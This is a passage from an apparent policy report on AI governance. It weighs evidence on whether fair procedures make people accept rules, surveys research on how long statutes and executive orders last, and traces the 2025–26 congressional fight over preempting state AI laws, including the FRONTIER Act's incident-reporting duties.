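| Expert decides after hearing the class, instead of without hearing it (real money) | 118 students | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| Fair class vote instead of a rigged one (real money) | 210 students | 0.14* | 0.25 |

Tyler's connection between perceived fairness and acceptance appeared in every experiment. But in 25 of the 27 main experiments, people who got their preferred outcome also rated the procedure as fairer, so their perception of fairness partly reflected satisfaction with the result. Even *b* may overstate the effect of procedure, because the researchers could not randomly assign beliefs about fairness, and people who accept a decision may then decide that the process was fair.

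Esaiasson and colleagues describe the outcome's effect as about twice the procedure's, but their figures suggest a wider gap. A simple average over the 27 main experiments gives about 0.04 for the procedure and 0.33 for the outcome, though this average is crude because some of the experiments share participants.

Acceptance rarely depended on whether experts or elected representatives made the decision, which is the comparison that matters most for AI rules. The experiments compared each with a direct vote, so we estimate the difference between them by subtracting one effect from the other. Among the Gothenburg adults, representatives had an advantage of about 0.09. In the five other pairs of vignettes, the difference ranged from 0.06 in favour of experts to 0.06 in favour of representatives, as one would expect if the choice had little or no effect.

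In the rigged vote, the experimenter sided with the option that had lost and made the class vote again. This lowered acceptance more than any other procedural change in the field experiments, though less than losing did. The result gives some support to Schmidt's view that a biased process does more harm than a good process does good.

Direct voting looks better when the measure is legitimacy rather than acceptance. Persson, Esaiasson and Gilljam (2012), in *The effects of direct voting and deliberation on legitimacy beliefs*, had 215 students in 12 classes either make a decision about money by secret ballot or leave it to their teacher, with or without a discussion beforehand. Voting and discussion each made the procedure seem more legitimate than a decision by the teacher alone, but classes that did both rated it no higher than classes that only voted. The students' sense of having had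 influence explained the effect, while their opinion of the decision's quality did not. This counts a little against the expectation that better-reasoned rules will seem more legitimate for that reason.

Persson and colleagues also report that in the same three researchers' *Which decision-making arrangements generate the strongest legitimacy beliefs?* (2012), all participants had ample discussion, and a direct vote produced stronger legitimacy beliefs than decisions by representatives or experts. In the later analysis by Esaiasson and colleagues, three field comparisons of this kind found that class votes raised students' perceptions of fairness by 0.20 to 0.27 but their acceptance of the result by at most 0.07.

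The national sample of adults reacted to a ban on begging, a live political dispute at the time, in much the same way as the schoolchildren reacted to a decision about a party, so the finding is not limited to a setting that little resembles a national legislature. Arnesen (2017), in *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability*, also found that people considered a decision much more acceptable when it went their way, while how much influence they had over it made little difference.

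Esaiasson and colleagues measured reactions to single decisions, and they accept that fair procedures may build trust in an authority over many years. Abiri's claim that durable policy depends on recognition concerns that longer period, so the experiments do not test it. They do give reason to doubt that a well-run hearing will reconcile opponents to a particular rule.

### Representatives chosen by lot

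Two of the Swedish experiments are relevant to citizens' assemblies because they compared representatives chosen by lot with elected ones. In one, 289 students read a vignette about religious symbols. The method of selection changed acceptance by 0.01, while getting the preferred outcome changed it by 0.39. In the other, a field experiment with 183 students and real money, the effects were 0.04 and 0.20. Neither effect of the selection method was distinguishable from zero.

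In the vignette, perceived fairness differed by 0.13 between the lottery and an election. Esaiasson and colleagues do not say which scored higher, but if they coded this comparison as they seem to have coded their others, the students thought the lottery less fair. That would fit Lafont's worry about people having to obey an assembly they took no part in.

These experiments are a weak test of real citizens' assemblies because they isolate selection by lottery and leave out the deliberation that is supposed to justify it. Real assemblies usually spend several weekends hearing witnesses and debating before making recommendations. Most also only advise, so people may react quite differently when a parliament adopts an assembly's proposal.

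### Explaining a decision to the people who lost

A body can explain its decision even to people who dislike it. De Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues (2011) compared decisions made in public and in private. People were more willing to accept the process when they had some insight into the reasoning, but a careful explanation afterwards could provide this about as well as an open meeting. An open meeting did better only if it showed the decision-makers arguing respectfully and rationally, which many legislatures would struggle to do.

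This result is encouraging for courts and agencies, since judges publish opinions and American agencies normally have to explain their regulations. It also supports part of Abiri's program for AI. He proposes plain-language letters of reasons for important decisions and a published rulebook describing what a system is meant to do. He expects these to help even where nobody can explain each output of a model.

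Esaiasson, Gilljam and Persson (2017), in *Responsiveness beyond policy satisfaction*, tested different ways for politicians to respond to citizens and then studied a real local decision. Listening and explaining won more acceptance than following majority opinion did, provided that people believed the politicians had paid attention. People who didn't get the decision they wanted rarely believed this, so explanations work least well on the people whose acceptance is in doubt.

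### Experts as drafters and overseers

In the Swedish experiments, participants learned who had made a decision and what it was. Researchers can also ask people which arrangement they would choose. In a conjoint experiment, each person compares two invented options whose features researchers vary at random. Researchers can then estimate the effect of each feature from thousands of choices.

*The importance of input and output legitimacy in democratic governance* (Strebel, Kübler and Marcinkowski, 2019) used this method with 5,000 people in eight metropolitan areas of France, Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The study varied the quality of a governing body's results, its democratic input and its process, the three kinds of legitimacy that Scharpf and Schmidt distinguish. Results influenced people's choices most. Input and process also mattered, largely regardless of how good the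 results were. This is evidence against the view that people care about procedure only when government performs badly.

People also attached somewhat more importance to democratic input when the body had more formal authority. This suggests that people would not object much to a committee of specialists advising on what counts as a reportable AI incident, but would object more if the committee could order a developer to stop training a model.

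In *Bring in the Experts?*, Bertsou (2022) studied at which stages of policymaking people want experts. In 2017, 7,357 people in Germany, France, Greece, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland and Romania each chose between two processes for making policy on one issue. The processes differed in who designed the policy, who made the final decision and who oversaw its implementation. The figures below are percentage-point changes in the chance that people chose a process when experts replaced elected politicians at one stage.

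| Stage | All issues | Climate | Security and counter-terrorism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing the policy | +9 | +18 | +10 |
| Taking the final decision | 0 | +8 | −4 (not distinguishable from zero) |
| Overseeing implementation | +9 | +13 | +12 |

People preferred experts for drafting and supervision, but on average had no preference between experts and a parliament for the decision itself. This division of roles resembles the delegated committee, which is easier to defend than a freestanding one under most theories of authority. People with high trust in national politics did not prefer experts, so the preference probably comes partly from distrust of politicians.

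Bertsou's respondents never learned what the experts or politicians had decided. This helps to explain why procedure looks more important in her results than in the Swedish ones, where participants always knew the outcome. People may well prefer that experts design policy in general and still reject an expert-designed policy they dislike.

Opinion polls can suggest much more support for rule by experts. The European Values Survey asks what people think of having experts, not government, make decisions according to what they believe is best. LSE (2016) reported that 83 percent of people in Poland and 84 percent in Romania viewed this favourably in 2015, as did over half of Americans. Yet in Bertsou's experiment two years later, Poles were 8 points less likely to choose a process if experts, instead of parliament, took the final decision. The wording may explain much of the difference. The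 poll compares experts with "government", which can bring to mind politicians people dislike, while the experiment compares them with a vote in parliament.

### Asking people about AI rules

Neither Bertsou nor Esaiasson and colleagues asked about AI. Of Bertsou's five issues, climate policy is the closest to AI, because it is technical and mistakes could affect the whole world. If the public sees AI in the same way, it could support experts even in making the final decisions. But security policy is also technical, and people did not prefer experts to make the final decisions on it. Also, most climate scientists work outside the oil companies, whereas many leading AI specialists work for the companies that the rules would bind. People might trust these specialists' knowledge and still not want them to write the rules.

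A survey about AI should ask about different kinds of experts separately. Rojon, Pilet and colleagues (2023) did this when they asked people in 15 European countries about possible government ministers, treating senior civil servants, university professors and business executives as separate groups. The equivalents for AI would be agency staff, independent scientists and employees of AI developers.

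International bodies also need to be treated as a separate option. Bertsou's respondents were 6.5 points less likely to choose a process if the final decision moved from their parliament to the European Union. On climate this penalty disappeared, and respondents preferred EU oversight to oversight by a parliamentary committee by 6 points. Some people seem willing to give up national control when a problem crosses borders, as AI risks do.

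Much polling on AI covers related questions rather than which bodies people would trust to regulate it. The exit poll from the 2026 midterms, for instance, measured how much AI mattered to voters. Support for regulation also does not show which regulator people would prefer.

The 15-day reporting duty would make a good test. Researchers could ask people whether they favour the duty, then tell each person, at random, that Congress, a federal agency, a panel of independent scientists, the developers or an international body had adopted or rejected it. They could then compare how much the rule-maker and the outcome each affect acceptance, as the Swedish experiments did. A court belongs on the list too, since none of the Swedish experiments included one. In the United States the answers would probably vary by party, because the Supreme Court's public standing has fallen and split along party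 lines since it overturned *Roe v. Wade* in 2022.

Procedural justice is supposed to help people accept decisions that go against them. But a reporting duty may be so popular that hardly any members of the public count as losers, and most of the losers here are companies.

### Why a company may react differently

A vignette records what one person says about a decision that has no consequences for her, but a company's response to a rule comes from executives, lawyers and engineers who may disagree. The engineers at an AI developer might fully accept California's right to demand incident reports while the legal department advises that a particular incident does not meet the statute's definition. Any one person's stated willingness to comply would be a poor guide to what the company does.

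Money and penalties also affect compliance. If a developer files its reports on time, an outsider cannot easily tell whether it respects the legislature or fears the attorney general. Tyler could ask people about both motives, but he relied on what they told him about their own behaviour.

The Swedish question also combines accepting a decision with complying with it, but a company can comply with a rule without accepting it. A developer might comply fully, filing every report on the fourteenth day, and still seriously threaten the rule's survival by spending the rest of the year lobbying Congress to preempt the duty. Ordinary citizens rarely have the means for such lobbying.

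All this suggests that companies care about outcomes even more than the participants in these experiments did. But procedure might matter more to companies than to those participants when a decision is about a single company. Esaiasson and colleagues distinguish policies that affect everybody, such as a tax rise, from decisions about a single party, such as refusing a building permit. Most research on procedural fairness concerns the second kind, and they say procedure may have a stronger effect there. A handful of frontier developers deal with the same officials repeatedly, often about their own conduct. OpenAI's managers may care a good deal about whether California gives the company a fair hearing over the Hugging Face attack, even if they care little about how many hearings the legislature held before passing SB 53.

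Researchers would learn more from what companies do than from asking their managers. They could compare how promptly and fully developers report similar incidents under a statute, an agency regulation and a voluntary promise. Since reports under SB 53 are secret, the state would have to run the comparison itself or give researchers access to them.

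## Why some rules last, and how their survival is measured

A company may comply with a reporting rule while working to have it repealed. Its chances of success depend on how many officials would have to agree to the repeal and on who would defend the rule. Political scientists have studied such questions mainly with American federal laws, agencies and executive orders. They use statistical methods from medicine, where researchers record how long patients live after treatment.

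### Survival and hazard

Let T be the number of years a rule lasts. The survival function, S(t) = P(T > t), gives the probability that the rule is still in force after t years. The hazard rate, h(t), is the probability that a rule ends in year t if it was still in force when that year began. To last three years a rule has to get through each of them in turn, so the probabilities multiply:

S(3) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × (1 − h(3))

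If the hazard is 10 percent every year, 73 percent of rules last at least three years and 35 percent last at least ten. In continuous time, the hazard is the probability that a surviving rule ends within a very short interval, divided by the length of that interval. The share of rules that survive past time t is then S(t) = exp(−H(t)), where H(t) is the hazard accumulated up to time t.

Some rules are still in force when a study ends, and nobody knows how long they will last. Statisticians call these cases censored, and survival models treat them as having lasted at least until the study ended. Lowande and Poznansky (2024), in *Executive action that lasts*, mention President Clinton's environmental justice order, which two later Republican presidents had opposed but left in force. Trump revoked it in January 2025, nearly 31 years after Clinton signed it.

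Leaving out rules that have already ended makes rules look more durable than they are. In 1976 Herbert Kaufman reported that only 27 of 421 federal agencies had ended. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, pointed out that Kaufman's sample excluded every agency that began after 1923 and ended before 1973. Lewis found that 251 of the 426 agencies that began between 1946 and 1997 had ended by the close of 1997. That is 59 percent, the figure given in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*, although Lewis's article prints 62 percent.

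Lewis counted an agency as terminated if its name, location and functions all changed at once, even if much of its work continued elsewhere. Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, for example, but gave its remaining functions to a new board. Many of his terminations may therefore resemble California's replacement of its children's data law more than an outright repeal.

### An invented comparison

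This example uses made-up numbers to show how the way a rule is made could affect how long it lasts. Suppose half of presidential elections change the president's party, and the new president then revokes a given executive order 80 percent of the time. The order has a 0.5 × 0.8 = 40 percent chance of ending after each election, so its chance of surviving three elections is 0.6³, or about 22 percent.

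Suppose Congress had passed the same rule as a statute. A hostile Congress and president arrive together after 20 percent of elections, and they then repeal the statute 30 percent of the time. The hazard is therefore 6 percent per election, and the statute has about an 83 percent chance (0.94³) of surviving three elections. At these rates, most such orders would be revoked within two elections, while it would take twelve for half of the statutes to be repealed.

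The multiplication assumes independence, meaning that the risk to the order at each election is the same whatever happened at earlier ones. This assumption fails in several ways. For example, if a president from the other party leaves the order alone, the next change of party brings back the party that issued it, which has little reason to revoke it. Counting only the changes that bring in the opposing party raises the order's calculated chance of survival from 22 to 28 percent.

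Rules also differ in how likely they are to end. Suppose half of the orders are contentious, with a 70 percent chance of ending at each election, and half are dull, with a 10 percent chance. The average hazard at the first election is still 40 percent. But the contentious orders tend to end first, so the average falls to 25 percent at the second election and 16 percent at the third, and about 38 percent of the orders survive all three. The average hazard falls even though no single order becomes safer. Age can also change the hazard for a single rule, as people come to depend on it or discover its faults.

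### What presidents revoke

Presidents revoke a much smaller share of orders than in the invented figures. In *To Revoke or Not Revoke?*, Thrower (2017) applied survival analysis to executive orders between 1937 and 2013. She found that how long an order lasted depended on both its fixed characteristics and the later political climate. Lowande and Poznansky corrected her data and extended them to January 2021, for a total of about 6,500 orders. Of those that weren't ceremonial, 74 percent had never been revoked.

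An order had an 11 percent chance of ending during the next full presidential term. That chance was about 4.5 percentage points higher when the next president came from the other party, and about 3 points higher for orders signed while the president's own party controlled Congress. If the chance were 11 percent in every term, about 70 percent of orders would survive three terms.

Many of these revocations were routine cleanup. Most came from presidents of the same party as the president who issued the order, and 29 percent came from that president himself. One order that Reagan signed in 1986 revoked more than 360 others, which his White House described as "obsolete or inactive". Those made up about 23 percent of all the revocations in Thrower's data. Many of the orders that nobody has revoked may also have stopped mattering long ago.

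New presidents revoke a few of their predecessors' orders. According to *Between Two Fires*, a later manuscript on how long presidents' policies endure, George W. Bush revoked 25 of Clinton's orders in his first year, Obama revoked nine of Bush's on taking office, and Trump revoked eleven of Obama's. On some subjects, reversal is almost automatic. Reagan's Mexico City policy barred American aid to foreign organisations that provide abortions, and from Clinton to Biden every president who took over from the other party reversed his predecessor's position on it. For such an order, the invented figure of 80 percent is too low. Whether that figure suits an order on AI depends on how sharply the parties disagree about AI.

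The statistical estimates are also sensitive to the choice of control variables. In a supplement, Lowande and Poznansky reran Thrower's models and found that adding or dropping controls could make the political effects positive, negative or indistinguishable from zero. The estimates for disagreement between the president who issued an order and later presidents varied least. Lowande and Poznansky suspect that part of the problem is that the models treat orders as independent, when one order often revokes several others and orders that amend each other tend to end together. They prefer to ask only whether an order ended in the next term, and the 11 percent figure comes from that simpler analysis.

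### How many people have to agree

George Tsebelis, in *Veto Players* (2002), defined a veto player as any person or body whose agreement is necessary to change a policy. An executive order has one veto player, the president, who can revoke an earlier order by issuing a new one, as Thrower observes. Repealing a federal statute normally requires the agreement of the House, the Senate and the president, and in practice it usually takes 60 of the 100 senators to end debate.

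Whether another veto player makes a rule safer depends on what the players want. Suppose a federal reporting deadline is 15 days, the House wants 10 and the Senate wants 30, and each prefers whichever deadline is closer to its own. The deadline stays at 15 because the Senate would block a shorter one and the House would block a longer one. A president who wants 20 days makes no difference, since the two chambers already block every change. But if the House also came to prefer 30 days, only the president would block a longer deadline, and he would accept anything up to 25.

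The history of repeal in Congress fits this account reasonably well. LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* (2015) describes a survival model of major repeals from 1877 to 2012. Repeals were less likely when the House and Senate were further apart in ideology, and more likely after voters had removed the coalition that passed the law. They were also more likely when an ideologically unified party had won its majority after a long time in the minority.

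Lewis's data on agencies allow a more direct comparison of statutes with executive action. He used a Cox model, which multiplies an unspecified baseline hazard by exp(βx) for each circumstance x, so a positive coefficient β raises the hazard and a negative one lowers it. The table converts some of his estimates.

| Circumstance | Coefficient | Hazard multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| President from a different party than when the agency began | 0.52 | 1.7 |
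| Same party holds the presidency and Congress | 0.67 | 2.0 |
| Country at war | 0.96 | 2.6 |
| Founders meant the agency to be temporary | 1.30 | 3.7 |
| Congress created the agency by statute | −0.73 | 0.5 |

The last row, the most important here, shows that in any given year an agency Congress created was about half as likely to end as one the executive created, holding the other variables in the model constant. The second row also supports the veto-player account. If the parties share power, an agency's supporters probably control at least one branch and can protect it there.

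Veto players also obstruct repairs. If a definition of reportable incidents misses the most important kind, fixing it requires agreement from the same people who would have to agree to repeal it. Counting veto players is more complicated for a state statute, because either the state's lawmakers or Congress can end it. A three-quarters requirement in a state legislature would not stop federal preemption.

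### Defenders, and money already spent

Congress's 1970s energy rule on daylight saving lasted less than a year, while its rule on the speed limit lasted two decades. Both faced the same veto players, so those cannot explain the difference, but the rules' effects on people probably can. Parents noticed the dark mornings under daylight saving at once. After road deaths fell sharply in 1974, safety groups and insurers defended the speed limit, mainly for safety rather than to save oil. Political scientists call this policy feedback: a rule changes who has an interest in politics and what they want, which affects whether the rule survives.

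Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) applies this idea to reforms meant to serve the general public. He argues that the contest continues after a law passes, and that a reform is more likely to last if firms reorganise themselves around it. After Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, existing carriers rebuilt their routes and new low-fare companies entered the market. Few people with influence then wanted the old controls back, and the agency that had administered them closed. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 removed many tax breaks in exchange for lower rates, but its benefits were spread thinly over millions of taxpayers. Lobbyists kept asking for the breaks to return, and Congress restored many of them.

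Laws that provide social benefits can still be undone. Scheffler (2024) describes how Congress and the courts repealed or cut back several important parts of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, despite the common belief that social benefits are almost impossible to remove. Some of these provisions had never taken effect, so they had no beneficiaries yet. Scheffler attributes the losses partly to trade-offs between passing the law and making it hard to undo.

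Lowande and Poznansky separate feedback from a simpler cause of durability, which is that some results are hard to reverse. If a president opens the seabed to drilling, the oil companies will fight a later ban, which is feedback, but the ban cannot restore the oil they have already extracted. Presidents revoked 21 percent of the orders that moved, released or assigned government property and staff, compared with 30 percent of other orders. The difference is moderate, and presidents cannot make every rule durable this way, because a rule on schools, for example, rarely involves property they control.

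A reporting duty like the one in SB 53 has few irreversible results, since repealing it would immediately stop future reports. Feedback may do a little more to help it last, because a developer that has already built an incident-detection system would save only the running costs if the duty were repealed, and may want its rivals to face the same expense. But an identically worded federal duty would suit that developer just as well, so its investment protects the duty's content more than California's statute.

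Presidential orders can also create defenders. *Persistent unilateral action* sets out a formal model in which a group too weak to win in Congress benefits from a sympathetic president's order. The order strengthens the group and reduces opposition, so the policy can outlast the president. The benefits would have to arrive before a hostile successor takes office.

If rules take time to gain defenders, they should be most vulnerable when new. Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell tested this sort of claim in *After Enactment* (2010), which followed every federal domestic program established between 1971 and 2003. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, Patashnik said they found that programs had a 4 to 5 percent chance of ending or changing substantially in each of their first ten years. At that rate, between 60 and 66 percent of programs would get through the decade without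 doing either.

Carpenter and Lewis (2004) found in *Political Learning from Rare Events* that an agency's risk of being abolished rises until about its fifth year and then declines. They argue that because abolishing an agency is costly and hard to reverse, politicians wait until they have seen enough of its performance to be fairly sure. If AI rules follow the same pattern, surviving the first year or two is weak evidence that a rule will survive the next five.

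### Protection from later majorities

Feedback depends on how people respond to a rule, but legislators can also try to secure its future when they write it. Terry Moe argued in 1989 that politicians do this because they expect to lose power. They give an agency's leaders fixed terms, put a commission in charge instead of one official whom the president can dismiss, or prescribe the agency's procedures in detail. These measures insulate the agency from the next majority. They also restrict its creators, who may give up some control to keep their opponents from having it.

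In 2002, Lewis pointed out that insulating an agency protects its decisions only while the agency exists, and he found that agencies often did not last. He suggested that detailed statutes, procedures or budget arrangements might protect a policy better. His later study, *Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (2004), found that agencies insulated from presidential control last significantly longer than others. This may be partly because Congress insulates the agencies it cares about most and would have defended them anyway.

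The democratic case for expert committees depends on the legislature's ability to take their power back. Insulating a committee with fixed terms and a separate budget makes that harder. A lightly insulated committee still answers to elected officials in the end, but one that no majority could realistically remove would be close to a freestanding committee, even if it was properly created.

### Broad and narrow coalitions

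Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, found that federal laws written by politically diverse coalitions were less durable than those written by strong, unified ones. They studied when Congress amended significant laws and related this to political conditions when each law passed, in particular whether government was divided and how far apart the two chambers were. They explain that a unified coalition can get the policy it wants and entrench it. A compromise between distant partners may also leave each of them with something to reopen. The finding is evidence against a plausible idea that often leads legislators to seek votes from both parties, which is that neither party will want to repeal a law it voted for.

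A diverse coalition is not quite the same as a large one. According to Lowande and Poznansky, Maltzman and Shipan also argued that future majorities can more easily revisit divisive laws. Together, these claims suggest that a law would be more likely to last if allies wrote it and few others strongly opposed it.

Other research links compromise to durability. Presidents were somewhat less likely to revoke executive orders issued during divided government, which Thrower attributes to such orders tending to be more moderate. *The roots of legislative durability*, a dissertation on all 268,935 provisions of federal law that Congress passed between 1789 and 2012, finds that provisions lasted longer when Congress deliberated at length, several committees reviewed them, and the rules let members propose amendments. Provisions that Congress voted on in the last moments of a session were less durable.

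Part of the disagreement may come from what each study counts. Maltzman and Shipan counted a law as changed whether Congress had weakened or strengthened it. If California adopted OpenAI's proposal to strengthen SB 53, the law would count as changed, even though its supporters would welcome the amendment. A diverse coalition might produce laws that need frequent adjustment but are rarely repealed.

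A rule's survival also seems to depend on what happens to the coalition that passed it. Berry, Burden and Howell found that changes in the party composition of Congress strongly affected whether programs survived and how large they were. In Lewis's data, agencies that were created when one party controlled both branches, and later faced the other party in control of both, were about 20 percent less likely to last ten years.

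### Which rules each body chooses to make

Presidents and legislatures make different kinds of rules, so comparing the survival rates of orders and statutes does not show how the choice between them affects survival. Suppose, in another invented example, that 90 percent of orders are routine and 95 percent of those survive, while the other 10 percent are contested and only 20 percent of those survive. Overall, 87.5 percent of orders survive. If every statute is contested and 80 percent survive, orders look more durable, even though a contested rule is four times as likely to survive if it is a statute.

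Selection can exaggerate the advantage of statutes too. A bill needs considerable support to become law, and that support would help protect the same rule if a president had issued it as an order. Presidents often issue orders because Congress has refused to act, so those rules start with powerful opponents. Lewis controlled for whether an agency was temporary and whether it had its own budget line, but not for how popular its purpose was at the start. The halved hazard he found may therefore reflect which agencies Congress chose to create as well as how hard statutes are to repeal.

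Abiri's claim that durable policy depends on recognition is even harder to test with these data. Lewis's model includes parties, wars and unemployment, but no measure of whether people thought an agency's creator had the right to create it. Thrower included the president's approval rating, but a president can be unpopular without anyone doubting his authority to sign orders. Even a good measure of perceived legitimacy would not settle the question, because respected bodies may choose to make popular rules, which would last anyway.

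Researchers could better isolate the effect of the route by comparing bills that passed by a vote or two with bills that failed by a vote or two and that a president or governor then issued as orders. Both groups would have started with similar support, so a difference in their survival would more likely come from the route. Such pairs are rare on any subject, and lawmakers have made too few AI rules to supply many.

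## Rules made by elected legislatures

Elected legislatures make AI rules through public argument, elections and recorded votes, and the losers can try again. A member proposes a bill, committees and interest groups bargain over the text, each chamber votes, and a president or governor signs or vetoes the result. The legislature may later postpone, amend or repeal the law. Supporters of this process often claim that it settles disputes, because opponents who had a fair chance to win will accept that they lost.

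Testing this claim requires defining settlement so that the record could show a dispute was not settled. One possible definition is that a dispute over a rule is settled once the rule's main opponents stop trying to remove its central provisions, even if they still want to change details. The Swedish experiments gave reason to doubt that losers accept a decision because the procedure was fair. But lobbyists and legislators take part in a long series of decisions, and they may give up for other reasons, such as repeated defeat or winning enough in bargaining.

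### A vote of 99 to 1

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill of more than 1,000 pages by 215 votes to 214. It included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for the bill, said afterwards that she hadn't known the moratorium was in it. Two Republican senators then agreed to shorten the moratorium to five years, but their deal collapsed within days. On July 1 the Senate voted separately on the moratorium, removing it from the bill by 99 to 1.

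The moratorium had survived in the House as a small part of a tax and spending bill, but it lost nearly all its support once each senator had to vote on it separately and in public. Ted Cruz, its leading supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it when he saw that he had lost, so the vote overstates how far senators agreed.

Later that year Republicans tried to add a similar provision to the annual defense bill and failed again. President Trump then issued an executive order against state AI laws. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) counts a House draft of June 2026 as the third attempt at preemption in Congress. Supporters of preemption had asked states in 2025 to give up their AI laws for ten years with no federal safety rules in exchange, but in the 2026 draft they reduced the period to three years and included federal rules.

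### From a 269-page draft to a narrower bill

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released that draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, on June 4, 2026. It would have required large frontier developers to write plans for severe risks, hire outside auditors and report critical safety incidents. According to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), the draft also offered $100 million a year to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests AI models. In return, it would have barred states for three years, or longer if Congress renewed the ban, from regulating how companies develop models. States could still have regulated what happens after a model's release, as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains, so most state AI laws would have survived. The draft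 would probably have overridden the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois.

Obernolte and Trahan asked for comments on their draft before introducing a bill. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, lists two large technology trade groups among the supporters. The critics of preemption include consumer groups and the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American trade unions. The co-chairs of the House Democrats' commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". A group of 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze.

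Much of this opposition was to the loss of state power rather than to the federal duties. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but judged that it would do more harm than good as written because it displaced so much state law. The AFL-CIO's president, Liz Shuler, said she would applaud a serious effort to regulate AI but would not accept limits on the states, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. The two sides nearly agreed on a reporting duty but disagreed about who should be able to strengthen it.

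The draft's length caused a separate problem. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that as a single bill it would have gone to as many as eight House committees, any of which could have delayed it. Obernolte and Trahan therefore split it up. Eleven bills on topics such as research and training cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The rules for frontier developers went into the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on July 23 with two more members from each party. The bill went to two committees (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026).

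### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers into three tiers by size. Each tier has its own duties and those of the tiers above it in this table. The money thresholds cover the preceding 36 months.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
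| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risks; pay for a yearly outside audit; register with the government |
| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development | Retain a government-licensed private verifier, which reports at least every six months |

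Counting spending as well as revenue makes sense because a company can train a very capable model before it earns much. California's SB 53 uses only revenue to decide which developers are large, so a well-funded developer with few customers would escape the duties reserved for large companies.

The federal reporting duty would also be stricter than California's. Developers would have 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days, counted from when they know enough to reasonably believe it has happened. The list of incidents is longer too. SB 53 covers a loss of control only if it leads to death or injury, whereas the FRONTIER Act would cover any loss of control of a frontier model. If the bill had been law in July 2026, OpenAI would very probably have had to report the Hugging Face attack.

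In exchange, states would lose the power to impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. The bill does not define "new", which could mean any obligation that federal law does not contain, or only those that a state creates after the bill passes. The second reading would not affect SB 53. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the kind the clause targets, so the sponsors intended the wider reading. But a judge might give more weight to the statute's wording than to a sponsor's summary.

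The clause would also leave a gap, because the federal duties apply only to companies that train models above the 10^26 threshold, while the ban on state rules protects every company that builds or owns an AI model. Federal law would not require a smaller developer to report a loss of control, and states could not require it either. States would keep their general laws, their protections for children and their rules on how businesses use AI.

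The three-year limit comes from the June draft. The later FRONTIER Act has no such limit, although, according to Keith, Utah legislator Doug Fiefia said at the December panel that it did. The FRONTIER Act's preemption would last until Congress changed it, so the bill would restrict the states for longer than the June draft, but on fewer subjects.

The bill does set time limits on orders by the Secretary of Commerce to suspend work on a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most, and a final order after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding based on current facts. If preemption had a similar limit, its supporters would have to show every few years that the federal rules were still adequate. Under the bill as introduced, the states and their allies would instead have to persuade both chambers and the president to restore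 the states' powers.

The bill could also become weaker as the technology improves, because it would let a new official in the Commerce Department raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but not lower them. Developers will probably learn to build dangerous models with less computing power, and only Congress could then bring those models under the rules.

### The midterms reopen the bargain

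In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a vote on a combined package in December. In the November elections, Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. The outline that Trahan published on November 19 would set minimum federal rules and leave more protective state laws in force. It would also cover more incidents than the earlier version and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors. Politico reported that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might proceed without him.

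The FRONTIER Act had not become law by the start of December, and the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Any bill not passed by then dies, and its supporters have to reintroduce it.

The election gave Democrats a reason to wait. Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) reports the view of Rebecca Kern, a journalist covering the subject, that Democrats could push for stronger safeguards in 2027 instead of accepting concessions from 2026. It quotes no deal close to passing. This complicates the claim that open contest produces settlement. The chance to try again after an election makes defeat easier to accept, but it also makes compromise less attractive to whichever side expects to do better next time.

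Democrats will still need Republican help to pass a federal law. Even if all 56 Democratic senators agree, they will need four more votes to end debate, and President Trump can veto the bill until his term ends in January 2029. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. The Democrats' gains do let them block federal laws they dislike, so for now Congress can displace state laws such as SB 53 only with Democratic votes.

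A federal floor would also create difficulties. Suppose federal law requires a report within 72 hours of any loss of control, and a state requires a report within 15 days of any incident on a much longer list. It isn't obvious which law is more protective. A judge would most likely have to decide, in a suit brought by a developer, unless Congress gave the job to an agency or let states add duties without requiring the two laws to be compared as a whole.

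Lawmakers can reasonably claim a mandate for more AI regulation, but not for choosing a federal minimum that states may exceed over a federal maximum that they may not. The NBC exit poll combined AI and data centers, so it doesn't separate voters angry about a data center's effect on their electricity bills from those who fear that companies will lose control of their models. An Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, which Hendrix cites, shows more clearly which direction the public favors. In that survey, 65 percent of Americans, including 53 percent of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Neither poll included a question about preemption.

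### How a vetoed bill came back

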